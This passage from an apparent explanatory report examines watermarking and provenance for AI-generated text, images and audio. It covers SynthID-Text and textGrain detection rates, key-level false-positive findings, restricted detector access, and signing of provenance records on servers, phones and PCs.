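The critics were largely wrong about prose, where the mark made no more difference than a new random starting point. A language model acting as judge preferred the marked answers 50.1% and 51.5% of the time. They were partly right about code for one of the two models. Llama lost about three percentage points, more than chance would easily explain, while Gemma lost nothing. The guarantee about averages does not rule out such a loss, because results with a single key can be somewhat better or worse on a given set of problems.

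*OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a report in The Verge that OpenAI's benchmark scores were similar for watermarked and unwatermarked text.

### Detection in prose and code

In the same experiment, the detector found about two in five marked answers at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and fewer than three in five at 400 tokens. On code, it did little better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the marked programs were identical, character for character, to their unmarked counterparts, so no detector could have told them apart. The programs were also short, with fewer than one in a hundred of Gemma's reaching 200 tokens.

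Nemecek and colleagues tested the published method on two fairly small open models, using the simple average as their detector. Google's public release also includes a trained detector, which may find more. Outsiders don't know what settings Anthropic uses for Claude, or whether it switches the mark off where the text is very predictable. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company has good reason to do so, because it gains almost nothing from marking such text. A service with its watermark switched on can therefore still produce a great deal of text with no detectable mark.

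### textGrain

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Like the non-distortionary schemes, it keeps each word's average probability unchanged, but it also limits how far the key can determine the choice. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the mechanism:

1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into blocks. They also select one of m columns and give every combination of block b and column j a random score G(b, j).
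2. The service fills in a table of probabilities π(b, j). Each row has to add up to the model's own probability for that block, and each column to 1/m. Within these limits, the service puts as much probability as it can on combinations with high scores, by maximising the sum of π(b, j) · G(b, j).
3. A further limit, the entropy budget, restricts the key's influence: KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ βH(P). Here π₀ is the table in which the column has no effect on the choice of block. H(P) is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, and β is a number from 0 to 1.
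4. The service draws a block according to the selected column, and then a token from that block in proportion to the model's original probabilities.

If β is 0, the key has no influence and there is no mark. A larger β gives a stronger mark. Under Gumbel-max, the key completely determines the choice, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. textGrain keeps some ordinary randomness, so answers can vary. To check a text, the detector looks up the score of each token's block, converts each score to a value that grows with the score, and adds up the values.

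Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's test results at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI said detection was "substantially lower" for subjects that allow less freedom in word choice, such as mathematics.

These rates are far above the 39% and 56% to 59% that Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text, but the tests used different models, texts and detectors. OpenAI also said textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it had tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large the difference is, if there is one, until somebody tests both methods on the same texts.

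### Loss through editing

Editing a text replaces marked words with unmarked ones and also damages the mark in the words that remain. In SynthID-Text, each token's scores depend on the four tokens before it. If an editor changes one of those four, the detector computes the wrong seed, and the token's scores become random.

Suppose an editor changes a randomly chosen quarter of the tokens. A token still counts towards the mark only if it and the four before it are unchanged, and the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. In the one-round example with different candidates, a text of 200 words would then have about 112 ones instead of 150. This is below the threshold of 117, so the detector would find only about a quarter of such texts. But a long unedited passage keeps its full signal, so a checker may have more success with one paragraph than with the whole document.

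OpenAI's published result is similar in size. Rijo reports that detection of textGrain fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed, but the headline doesn't include the passage length. If the passages were 200 or 400 tokens long, as in the other tests, the detector missed about four fifths of the texts it would have found before editing.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is less suited to heavily edited text than Gumbel-max. They consider texts of n tokens in which a share n^−p of the tokens still carries the mark and the model's uncertainty about each token is n^−q. As n grows, textGrain with a fixed number of columns can be detected reliably only if p + q is below ½, while Gumbel-max can be detected reliably if 2p + q is below 1. If q is 0.2, the limit on p is therefore 0.3 for textGrain and 0.4 for Gumbel-max. For 1,000 tokens, these values correspond to surviving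 shares of about 13% and 6%, although the theorem describes a trend as texts get longer, not an exact limit for any one length.

The weakness comes from the limited number of columns, not from the entropy budget. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also propose a detector that uses the same token scores more efficiently, so OpenAI may be able to detect more edited text without changing how it marks the text.

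Anthropic expects Claude's mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. In earlier research that Nemecek and colleagues reviewed, paraphrasing with a second model greatly weakened marks of this type, and translation removed them. Anthropic adds that it is arguable whether completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is fair if a person rewrote it, but less so if another AI model did.

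Making a mark more robust also makes it easier to forge. In a May 2026 study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) found that existing methods come close to meeting each requirement separately, but no single method meets all of them. If a mark survives substantial changes, someone can alter the meaning of a text and leave the mark in place, so that the provider appears responsible for the new version. Marks that can't be forged in this way are easy to remove.

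### Images and audio

Pictures and sound have far more room for a mark than text does. Any change to a word produces a different word, but software can change the colour of a pixel too slightly to see, and a picture can have millions of pixels. Software can also change a recording too slightly to hear.

Google's SynthID for images uses neural networks to hide a pattern in a picture and later detect it. Developers of such systems usually train the hiding and detecting networks together. The first network adds the pattern, the training program compresses, crops or otherwise alters the picture, and the second network tries to read the pattern. Over many rounds, the first network learns to make patterns that are hard to see and survive these changes. Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID.

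Stable Signature builds its mark into the generator's decoder, but SynthID for images can mark a finished picture. A service can therefore keep the same watermark when it replaces its image model, and a company can use the watermark on pictures from a generator Google did not make. Google shares the technology with other companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API. OpenAI also puts an inaudible SynthID mark in audio from its supported products.

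### Signing files on the server

An inference service can also attach Content Credentials to a file before the user receives it. The signing key stays in the provider's data centre, where users cannot reach it. OpenAI began signing images from its DALL·E 3 generator in 2024 and later added credentials to output from its ImageGen and Sora models. Its images now normally carry both signed metadata and a SynthID watermark, according to OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026).

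Anthropic adds a signed credential to files that Claude produces in supported formats, including PNG and JPEG. The credential indicates that Claude made or processed the file, so a photograph that Claude converted to another format could carry the same credential as a diagram it drew from scratch.

Credentials can only be attached to files, so signing covers less output than the text watermark does. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that supported models also watermark their text on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, but files receive credentials only where a platform offers Claude's own file-generation features. If a developer gets text from Claude through Google Cloud and puts it into a PDF with other software, the PDF will contain watermarked text but have no credential.

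### Logs for later lookup

The provider can also identify its output without marking it, by keeping a copy of each output and searching the copies later. A stored hash of each output is enough to find exact copies, but to find edited text the provider has to search for similar passages. As with picture fingerprints, looser matching finds more edited copies but also produces more false matches. Standard phrases and short answers are especially likely to match by accident, because many people write them independently.

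Unlike a watermark, a log works for code and short factual answers, because it doesn't depend on the model having had a choice of words. A log that includes the prompt also shows what the user asked for, so it can distinguish an essay that the model wrote from one that it heavily revised, which a watermark can't do.

The drawback of logging is that the provider has to store its users' conversations and search them for other people. Dathathri and colleagues list the scale of the record, the coordination it requires and the loss of privacy as reasons to look for other methods. A log also can't identify output that the provider has deleted or agreed not to keep. According to Creatives Unite, an early draft of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content listed fingerprinting or logging as possible techniques. The text detectors that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced look for watermarks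 and do not search past conversations.

### Current deployments

| Service | Text watermark | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | SynthID-Text | Gemini chatbot, since 2024 |
| Claude | A version of SynthID-Text | Worldwide since August 2026, first for new models and then for older ones |
| ChatGPT and Codex | textGrain | Eligible users in the EU, in a rollout that began in October 2026 |
| OpenAI API | textGrain | Worldwide for selected models, if the customer switches it on |

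Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their text watermarks in response to the EU's AI Act. Anthropic applies its mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region, and users cannot turn it off. OpenAI chose to start with the EU and said in October that the rollout there would take several weeks. It is unclear whether the rollout has finished. OpenAI also plans to extend the watermark to its models on partners' cloud platforms and to release the technology as open source. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

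Anthropic has expanded Claude's text watermarking since the launch, and by early December 2026 it listed 19 watermarked models, including some released long before August. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and top-p and top-k limit the choice to the most likely tokens. A low temperature or a narrow selection leaves less randomness for the watermark to use, and there is none if the model always picks the most likely token.

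### Output from elsewhere

An inference service can mark all the text, pictures and sound it delivers without its users' cooperation. It can also start marking or correct a faulty mark overnight, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

A service can mark only the output of the models it runs. Each provider uses its own key and often its own method, so the detector for Claude's mark cannot recognise text from ChatGPT or Gemini. About 190 organisations had signed the EU's code of practice by August 2026, but Nemecek and colleagues found no shared way to check a text against all their marks. Someone with a text of unknown origin would have to ask each provider in turn, and the text could still be AI-generated even if none of them found a mark.

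The service also has no information about where a user's material came from. If someone pastes in their own essay and asks Claude to correct only the spelling, Claude chooses few of the words, and the result probably has no detectable mark. If they ask for a translation, Claude chooses every word, and the whole text carries the mark even though a person wrote the original.

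## False alarms, and who can check a watermark detector

A provider's detector can also report a mark in a text that has none. OpenAI aims for a false positive rate of 1% with textGrain, so its detector should flag about one in a hundred unmarked texts. The share of flagged texts that are marked also depends on how many of the texts checked carry a mark and how many of those the detector finds, so it may not be 99%.

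Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 9,000 written by students and 1,000 by a watermarked model, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the students' essays, or 90. If it detects 80% of the model's essays, the rate OpenAI reported for short psychology passages, it correctly flags 800, so 90 of its 890 flags are wrong. If it detects only 17%, the rate OpenAI measured after changing a quarter of the words, it correctly flags 170, so 90 of its 260 flags are wrong.

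| AI-written essays | Detection rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 80% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 17% | 170 | 90 | 35% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 80% | 80 | 99 | 55% |

In the last row, most flags are false even though the detector is as good as in the first.

Checking every essay for several providers' watermarks adds false alarms. If ten detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and make their errors independently, nearly 10% of unmarked essays will be flagged by at least one detector. Neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate covers essays that a student wrote and a model then edited, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed texts.

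### The error rate of a single key

These figures assume that the detector meets its 1% target, but *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it may not.

Many detectors calculate a p-value, which is the probability that an unmarked text would get such a high score by chance. They flag a text if its p-value is no higher than the target α, for example 0.01. The calculation usually treats the secret key as random, so it only limits the false positive rate (FPR) averaged over all possible keys k:

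average of FPR(k) ≤ α

But a provider normally picks one key and uses it for everything, so the people whose texts it checks need a stronger guarantee, that FPR(k) ≤ α for the key in use. Suppose that 90% of keys never flag an unmarked text, while the other 10% flag one in ten unmarked texts. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a provider that picks one of the worse keys has a rate of 10%.

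Dao and colleagues tested six text watermarks: KGW, Gumbel-max, TextSeal, GaussMark, textGrain and SynthID-Text, the last with two detectors. They also tested three image watermarks: Stable Signature; Tree-Ring, which puts a pattern in the random noise from which a generator builds a picture; and VideoSeal, which hides a string of bits in a finished picture. The unmarked text came from 12 collections, including web pages, Wikipedia, court documents, emails and Python code. The unmarked images came from 8 collections, including everyday photographs, chest X-rays and screenshots.

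For each method, they drew 1,000 random keys and ran the detector on up to 10,000 items from each collection. Each text was the first 1,000 tokens of a document. They called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of a collection at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. A sound key would exceed that limit by chance less than once in a thousand times.

Every method with a formula for its p-value met the 1% target on average across keys, but each had some bad keys. In each method's worst collection, the share of bad keys ranged from 4.3% for VideoSeal to 17.1% for GaussMark, with textGrain at 4.5%.

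Bad keys arise because unmarked texts often repeat the same word sequences. The version of KGW in the test chooses its green list from the single preceding token, and "the" comes before many common nouns. If a key makes those nouns green after "the", it raises the score of almost every English text. SynthID-Text and textGrain use the four preceding tokens, and any particular run of four tokens is rare. When Dao and colleagues changed a simplified KGW detector from one token to four, the share of bad keys fell from 11.8% to zero on web text. On code it fell only from 8.1% to 1.6%, because programs repeat long passages such as licence notices. The drawback of using more tokens is that each edit damages more of the mark.

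### Calibration on one kind of text

A provider can also calibrate the detector for its own key by running it on a large set of unmarked texts and setting the threshold so that it flags 1% of them. This works for a fixed key, but only if the texts that people check later resemble the calibration texts.

Dao and colleagues calibrated each text watermark key on 10,000 web pages and each image watermark key on 10,000 everyday photographs. After calibration, almost no keys were bad on further items from the same collections, but the share of bad keys often rose on other kinds of material. It rose from 7.5% to 23.8% for KGW keys on Python code, and from 4.3% to 40.1% for Tree-Ring keys on chest X-rays.

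The most serious failures came from one of SynthID-Text's two detectors. The simpler detector averages the scores and has a formula for the p-value. The other uses a trained scoring model and has no such formula, so it depends entirely on calibration. With a target of 1%, the trained detector gave these results:

| Unmarked texts | Share flagged, averaged over 1,000 keys |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.4% |
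| Web pages from the calibration collection | 1.1% |
| Patents | 1.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.0% |
| Chat logs | 7.7% |
| Enron emails | 10.7% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 20.4% |
| Court documents | 20.8% |
| Python code | 34.1% |

For the last five kinds of text, all 1,000 keys were bad. In the worst cases, the false positive rate exceeded 40%. Dao and colleagues illustrate these extremes with SynthID-Text on Python code and Stable Signature on screenshots of web pages. If the university in the example had checked 10,000 programs instead of essays, an average key would have produced about 3,070 false flags, three times the number of AI-written programs.

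Calibration also goes out of date. When Dao and colleagues calibrated keys on web text from one year and tested them on text from later years, the trained SynthID detector deteriorated fastest. textGrain and the simpler SynthID detector hardly changed.

How often Google's and Anthropic's own detectors raise false alarms is unclear. Dao and colleagues suspect that a version of the trained detector is in use but could not confirm it. A company could also calibrate on a wider range of texts than they did. They had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report. The watermark does not seem to cause SynthID-Text's false alarms, because the simpler detector looks for the same mark, and its average false positive rate was at most 1% in every collection when it used its formula.

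### A stricter threshold

Dao and colleagues propose a correction that needs no calibration texts. The provider divides its target α into two parts. One part, a, is the highest false positive rate it will accept from its key. The other, b, is the highest chance it will accept of having picked a key that exceeds that rate. The provider then flags a text only if the p-value is at most a × b.

For a target of 1%, a and b can both be 0.5%. The threshold is then 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or one in 40,000, and the false positive rate averaged over all keys is at most that. If more than 0.5% of keys had a rate above 0.5%, those keys alone would push the average over this limit. So at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate that high. The chance of either picking one of those keys or getting a false alarm with any other key is at most 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%.

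No bad keys remained in any collection for the methods that have a formula. The stricter threshold also makes the detector miss more marked texts, though few of the long ones:

| Text watermark, 1,000 tokens | Detected at 0.01 | Detected at 0.000025 |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain, rebuilt | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| KGW | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| TextSeal | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Gumbel-max | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| SynthID-Text, simpler detector | 97.8% | 93.4% |
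| GaussMark | 99.4% | 89.4% |

The differences between methods are partly due to the models that wrote the texts. For the three image watermarks, detection fell by at most 0.1 points.

Raising the threshold reduces detection more for short or edited texts. In the earlier example of a one-round SynthID-Text mark in 200 words, the threshold would rise from 117 ones to about 129. The detector would still find almost every unedited text. But after an editor has changed a quarter of the words, it would find about one text in a hundred, down from one in four at the lower threshold.

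The correction requires a p-value that is valid for any kind of text, so it cannot fix SynthID-Text's trained detector. Calibration on n texts also cannot produce a p-value below 1/(n + 1), so a provider would need about 40,000 calibration texts for each key to reach the threshold. Even then, the p-value would not be guaranteed valid for texts unlike those used in calibration. AI detectors that do not rely on a watermark, such as GPTZero and Pangram, have the same weakness. Dao and colleagues advise against using calibrated detectors where a false alarm could do serious harm, as in an accusation of academic misconduct.

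### Claims that outsiders can and cannot test

Dao and colleagues could test published methods, but not the detectors that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI run. Nemecek and colleagues consider this lack of outside verification the main failure in how companies have introduced text watermarks. They sorted the claims that users and companies made after Anthropic's August announcement according to who could settle them.

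| Who can settle the claim | Examples | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Claude's text contains no hidden characters; the published SynthID-Text method does not harm prose | Inspection of the text; experiments on open models |
| Outsiders with the company's help | The watermark does not make Claude's own answers worse; Claude's mark survives light editing | Answers from the same model with and without the mark; a detector that reports a score |
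| New institutions | The watermark cannot identify a user | An independent audit of how the company assigns its keys |

Many claims belong in the first row for the published method but in the second for the commercial product. For example, Nemecek and colleagues experimented on Gemma and Llama, so their results cannot establish that Claude's code is unaffected. The dispute over identification is harder to settle because a company could give each customer a separate key without visibly changing the text. Neither an accusation from outside critics that Anthropic does this nor a denial from the company could be proved.

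Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies:

1. Companies release matched answers with and without the watermark, and a detector that shows its score and the threshold for a positive result.
2. They disclose their settings, including whether they switch the mark off for predictable text and how much output this affects.
3. Accredited auditors examine how companies manage their keys. Companies also publish their detectors' calibration and error rates, and people can dispute a result without relying on the company alone.
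4. Everyone evaluates watermarks by a common protocol, with separate results for different languages and kinds of content.
5. Providers agree on a common interface, through which a checker can submit a text and get a score from each provider's detector.

A company can do the first two on its own, but the others need institutions or agreements that do not yet exist. Nemecek and colleagues say that disclosing the settings should not make watermarks easier to remove, because the attacks that work do not depend on those settings.

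The findings on calibration strengthen the case for the third remedy. A company can accurately report a 1% false positive rate on its own test set while its detector flags a third of human-written programs. Dao and colleagues ask researchers to report results for many keys and several kinds of content, along with any calibration data. An auditor with access to the key in use could measure its error rate directly, without the company having to publish the key.

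### Access to detectors

By early December 2026, the public could check many images and recordings for a watermark, but not text from the main commercial services.

| Provider | Open to everyone | Text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID Detector for images, video and audio | No public service listed |
| OpenAI | Checkers for images and audio | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
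| Anthropic | Checker for Content Credentials in files | Private preview for eligible organisations |

Google released its detector to early testers in 2025, and its *SynthID Detector* announcement invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waitlist. Engadget's *SynthID Detector can check media to see if it was generated* reported then that the portal would also accept text. The version now open to everyone covers images, video and audio from Google and its partners, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, which does not mention text. Organisations that wanted to build the check into their own software could register for early access to an API, InfoQ (2026) reported in May. The open-source version of SynthID-Text cannot identify Gemini's text without Google's secret key.

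OpenAI began taking applications to use its text detector on 5 October and decides them case by case. Rijo writes that the detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and that it does not reveal the user, the prompt or the conversation.

Anthropic promised a detection API in August and now offers it in a private preview. Those eligible include regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations, as well as some companies that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Its public tool looks only for signed credentials. According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, the tool runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the device.

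Aaronson, who proposed Gumbel-max, is "gratified" that the EU passed its law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools, according to *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026).

### Public or restricted detectors

Restricted access is hardest on people a detector has wrongly flagged. Anthropic's list of eligible groups includes educational organisations but not individual writers, so a university may be able to check an essay even if the student who wrote it cannot. Nemecek and colleagues object that the company calibrates the detector, decides who may use it and settles disputes about the results. Wider access would let accused people run their own checks and let researchers look for errors like those Dao and colleagues found.

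OpenAI kept its text detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The essay example supports this caution, since a university that treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse 90 students. But approved users can also misread a result, and restricting access doesn't reduce the detector's error rate. The European Commission's May study defines accessibility as both how easily people can check a mark and how well they can interpret the result. By that definition, a public detector that returns only yes or no would not be fully accessible.

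Open detectors also carry a security risk, because people trying to remove a mark or copy it onto other content can check whether they have succeeded. They would learn more from a detailed score than from a yes or no, but researchers need scores to measure how well a mark survives editing. Keeping a detector secret offers less protection against rewriting, which can destroy a text mark even if the editor has no detector. Google and OpenAI have already accepted the risk for images and audio by opening their detectors to everyone.

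Nemecek and colleagues suggest two compromises. Companies could give detailed scores only to accredited organisations, or use watermarks that anyone can check, but not forge, with a public key. The detectors for SynthID-Text and textGrain instead need the same secret key that creates the mark. A public key would do little to prevent removal, since anyone trying to remove the mark could check whether it was gone.

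## Operating systems and apps on the user's own device

Phones and laptops can run some AI models locally. When someone uses one of these models to rewrite a paragraph or erase a shop sign from a photo, the request may never reach a provider's server, in which case no server can mark or log the result. The operating system is in a better position to do so because apps depend on it for files, the camera, the keyboard, the clipboard and any AI models that come with the device.

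### What an operating system could record

An operating system can follow several apps over time, while a remote service has information only about its own exchange with the user. The operating system could record that the camera app saved a picture, that an editing app opened it and called the built-in image model, and that a messaging app sent the result.

Windows and macOS already attach a simple record of origin to many downloaded files, so that they can warn the user before opening a program from the internet. The record is unsigned and is not included when someone uploads the file, so it is of little use to anyone else.

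| Event | What the operating system could record | What it would not know |
|---|---|---|
| An app calls the system's built-in AI model | The app, the time, the input and the output | What happens to the output on other devices |
| An app runs an AI model of its own | The files the app opens and saves | That a model took part, unless the app reports it |
| The user pastes text from a browser | That the text came from the browser | Whether a person or a chatbot wrote it |
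| The user types text | Each key press and its timing | Whether the user was copying from another screen |
| The user opens a downloaded picture | The download | How somebody made the picture |

A student can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it into a laptop. The laptop receives ordinary key presses, and improving its security would not change that. The absence of a call to a built-in model is therefore weak evidence that AI was not involved, although the presence of one is good evidence that it was.

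### Signing on a server and on a device

Other people can rely on a device's record only if they have reason to believe it. Young and colleagues compare signing in a data centre with signing on the user's own machine. Suppose somebody erases the shop sign from the flooded-street picture on a laptop, and the laptop then signs a manifest that mentions the AI edit. Four things have to be secure:

1. **The program that assembles the manifest.** It has to describe the edit accurately.
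2. **The key that signs the manifest.** Only the proper program should be able to use it.
3. **The inputs.** These are the edited picture and the report that AI was used. The manifest program did not make the edit, so it has to rely on the editing program's account.
4. **The channel between the two programs.** Someone who controls it can swap the picture or the report before the manifest program receives them.

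The provider controls all four in a data centre, and its administrators want the service to work properly, but the person who controls them on a laptop may want a false manifest.

Young and colleagues consider the program and the key the easier part of the problem. Engineers could use existing technology to build a protected component that collects some facts from the machine, accepts others from the app, signs the manifest and returns the finished file. The inputs and the channel are harder because even a component that works perfectly can sign a false report from a compromised app.

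### Stealing a key and misusing it

Many PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can create a private key and keep it from leaving the chip. A program that needs a signature sends the chip a hash and gets the signature back. Someone who copies everything on the disk still doesn't have the key.

The chip receives only a hash of the manifest, so it cannot check whether the manifest is true. If an attacker's program gets the chip to accept its request, the resulting signature is as valid as any other. Young and colleagues warn that such a program could sign in the real user's name. It could also bypass a generator's safety limits and sign the result as though the limits had applied.

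Protecting the key against theft is still useful because an attacker with a stolen key can sign files on any machine until the certificate authority revokes the certificate, whereas an attacker who can only misuse the key needs continued access to the device. But a checker who receives a single false manifest cannot tell whether the key that signed it is still safe in its chip.

### PCs and phones

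Hiding the key is not enough on a PC, because an owner with administrator rights can still replace the programs that use it or alter them while they run. Young and colleagues say that securing PCs would require redesigning most applications, in some cases to run parts of them inside protected hardware. PCs might also need secure connections from their sensors, a fixed list of apps that may request signatures, and a ban on statements written by users. However, a fixed list could exclude small developers, and the ban would prevent photographers from adding signed captions.

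Phones offer stronger protection because Android and iOS normally deny the owner administrator rights. Some owners remove this restriction (known as rooting), but both systems can detect rooted phones.

Google uses these protections to decide which apps may sign. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that Google's certificate authority requires evidence from the phone's hardware before issuing a certificate. The evidence shows whether the phone is genuine, whether it started a certified version of Android, how recent its security updates are, and which app created the signing key. An unregistered app should therefore not get a certificate, even on a genuine phone, which limits the misuse of keys as well as their theft.

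With this system, the camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phones reached Assurance Level 2, the highest grade C2PA's conformance programme had defined by September 2025. Lynch and Hanna said at the time that only Android allowed mobile apps to reach that level. They also acknowledged that the security of any signed statement depends on the app and operating system being sound and up to date.

Other Android developers can use the same hardware evidence and key storage in their own apps. These tools help an app sign its own work securely, but they don't give Android a record of what happened to a picture as it passed between apps. In January 2026, Young and colleagues described a shared signing component that engineers could build for PCs, and that the system maker's own apps and selected others could use.

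### Missing and false labels

Young and colleagues expect local signing to lead to misleading provenance, including AI content with no manifest and authentic content marked as synthetic. The owner of a PC might disable the program that reports AI use, so a generated picture would have no manifest. A program that can use the signing key might also attach a validly signed "AI-generated" manifest to a real photograph of a flood.

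Missing labels do more harm if people expect them. Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on some AI content wrongly assume that unlabelled content is free of AI. Google therefore prefers to distinguish media with verifiable evidence of how they were made from media without it.

False manifests from PCs could also damage trust in better-protected manifests from data centres. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard addresses this by letting developers obtain certificates that reflect how secure the signing environment was. But viewers benefit only if they see and understand that information. Young and colleagues point out that one platform might display the security level while another hides weakly protected manifests, which would probably confuse people.

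Signing everything in a data centre is a poor alternative for people who record events without a reliable internet connection. Young and colleagues say online signing will be neither feasible nor desirable in many high-risk situations. A weakly protected manifest can also be useful where nobody has much reason to falsify it, such as in an office's own records of which illustrations involved AI, but it is poor evidence in a dispute with the machine's owner.

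### Checking on the device

Young and colleagues see fewer problems with checking credentials on a user's device than with creating them there. An owner who tampers with the checking software mostly deceives themselves, so the system can safely let any app use that software. A checker built into the operating system or firmware would also have a known level of security.

This reasoning doesn't cover malware, which can change the result before the user sees it. It also doesn't help someone looking at another person's screen, because that person may have altered the software. A checker on a well-secured phone can correctly validate a manifest from a poorly secured PC, so the checker would also need to show how securely the manifest was made.

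Google Photos already validates Content Credentials in JPEG images and displays them in its "About" panel. Checking for a SynthID watermark usually involves sending the file elsewhere. Google DeepMind says people can upload an image, video or audio clip and have Gemini, Search or Chrome look for the mark. WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) reports that Apple's Photos app has no SynthID reader, so iPhone users have to upload pictures to Google's web detector.

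### AI edits that phones now mark

Google and Apple both mark some edits in the photo apps they supply.

| Tool | Signal | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Reimagine, in Google Photos | SynthID watermark | February 2025 |
| AI editing tools in Google Photos | Content Credentials | Announced for the Pixel 10 in 2025 |
| Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing, in Apple's Photos | SynthID watermark | Version 27.2 of Apple's systems, October 2026 |
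| Apple's Image Playground and Image Wand | SynthID watermark | Version 27.2 |

Apple (2026) announced in June that photos adjusted with its AI tools would automatically carry an invisible watermark. These tools include Clean Up, which removes objects, Extend, which adds scenery beyond a photo's edges, and Spatial Reframing, which shifts the viewpoint. The watermark arrived with iOS 27.2 and the matching versions for iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset. KBY Technologies' *iOS 27.2 Invisible AI Watermark in Photos* explains that untouched camera photos have no watermark, and that older pictures get one only if the user edits them again with a listed tool.

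Some small AI edits remain unmarked. WinFuture reports that Apple's Photos marks every extended or reframed picture but not minor Clean Up retouches. Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warns that some edits may be too small for SynthID to label and detect, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background. But a small edit, such as removing a number plate, could matter far more than a large one, such as adding a wide strip of sky.

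A picture that carries the mark may be almost entirely genuine, as in KBY Technologies' example of a beach photo from which someone has removed a bin. The detector would report AI involvement, but WinFuture notes that it cannot distinguish an altered photograph from a fully generated picture. Someone with an ordinary phone could therefore carry out the attack that Young and colleagues describe, discrediting a real photograph by making a trivial AI edit.

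The iPhone's watermark gives little detail, but its metadata gives more. In Apple's *Camera and Photo Technologies Group Lab* (2026), an engineer explained that iOS 27 updates a photo's Exif and IPTC fields, which are standard places to describe a picture, and that the IPTC entry depends on which AI tool the user chose. The Photos app shows this in its information panel. However, the metadata is unsigned and easier to remove than the watermark.

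WinFuture also reports that Apple adds Content Credentials, but Apple's own statements give less support for this. When a developer asked Apple's engineers whether iOS 27 used "metadata or content credentials", the answer mentioned only Exif and IPTC.

Google Photos adds signed credentials to any image that the user edits with its AI tools. If a JPEG already has credentials, the app also updates them after ordinary edits such as cropping. It doesn't add credentials to photos that have none and get only ordinary edits, so many edited photos will still have no signed history.

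Some of these tools also depend on a remote service. Image Playground comes with the operating system, but its new model runs on Apple's servers. Apple can therefore control both the model and the app that displays the picture, and could add a mark in either place. A different editing app on the same phone may use another company's model, and whether its pictures carry a mark depends on that app and model.

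The marks come from particular tools, so they don't form a system-wide history. If the user moves a picture from Google Photos to an editor that doesn't support Content Credentials, the signed history stops there, even though Android handled the file throughout.

### Attesting that a person typed a text

For text, the closest equivalent of a camera's signature would be a signed statement that somebody typed it. The operating system would have to record which characters came from the keyboard and which from the clipboard, then sign that record together with a hash of the finished text. C2PA's format for plain text documents could hold the signed record.

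Such a statement could show that an essay was pasted in all at once, but not that someone had retyped it from a chatbot. At 40 words a minute, retyping a 1,500-word essay takes less than 40 minutes. The timing of key presses might help, since people who are composing often pause, delete words and move sentences, while copying tends to be steadier. But this evidence is statistical and would produce false alarms. A student who writes a draft by hand and then types it up would look like someone copying from a chatbot, and a person who dictates would produce hardly any key presses.

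The four requirements for local signing apply here too. Software and attached devices can send simulated key presses, so the secure input channels that Young and colleagues discuss for sensors would have to include the keyboard. Even a fully protected keyboard could show only that someone entered these words on this device, not where the words came from.

A history of drafts is better evidence of authorship because it shows how the argument developed, but a writer can still type in an AI's suggestions at every stage. A school that wanted to rely on either kind of record would need to know how often doing so would lead it to suspect honest writers, including those who dictate or draft on paper.

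## Trusted-execution hardware and remote attestation

The owner of a PC can get a valid signature on a false record by tampering with the software that requests it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes this much harder, because even the operating system cannot read or change the code and data inside it. Phones use similar hardware to protect signing keys, and on servers a TEE can now hold an entire AI model.

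*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes one such arrangement. The model runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Using Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the rest of the server never has, and it detects tampering. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode extends this protection to the GPUs, which do most of the model's arithmetic, and encrypts the data that travels to and between them. The data centre's operator can therefore run the model but can't read the prompts or alter the code.

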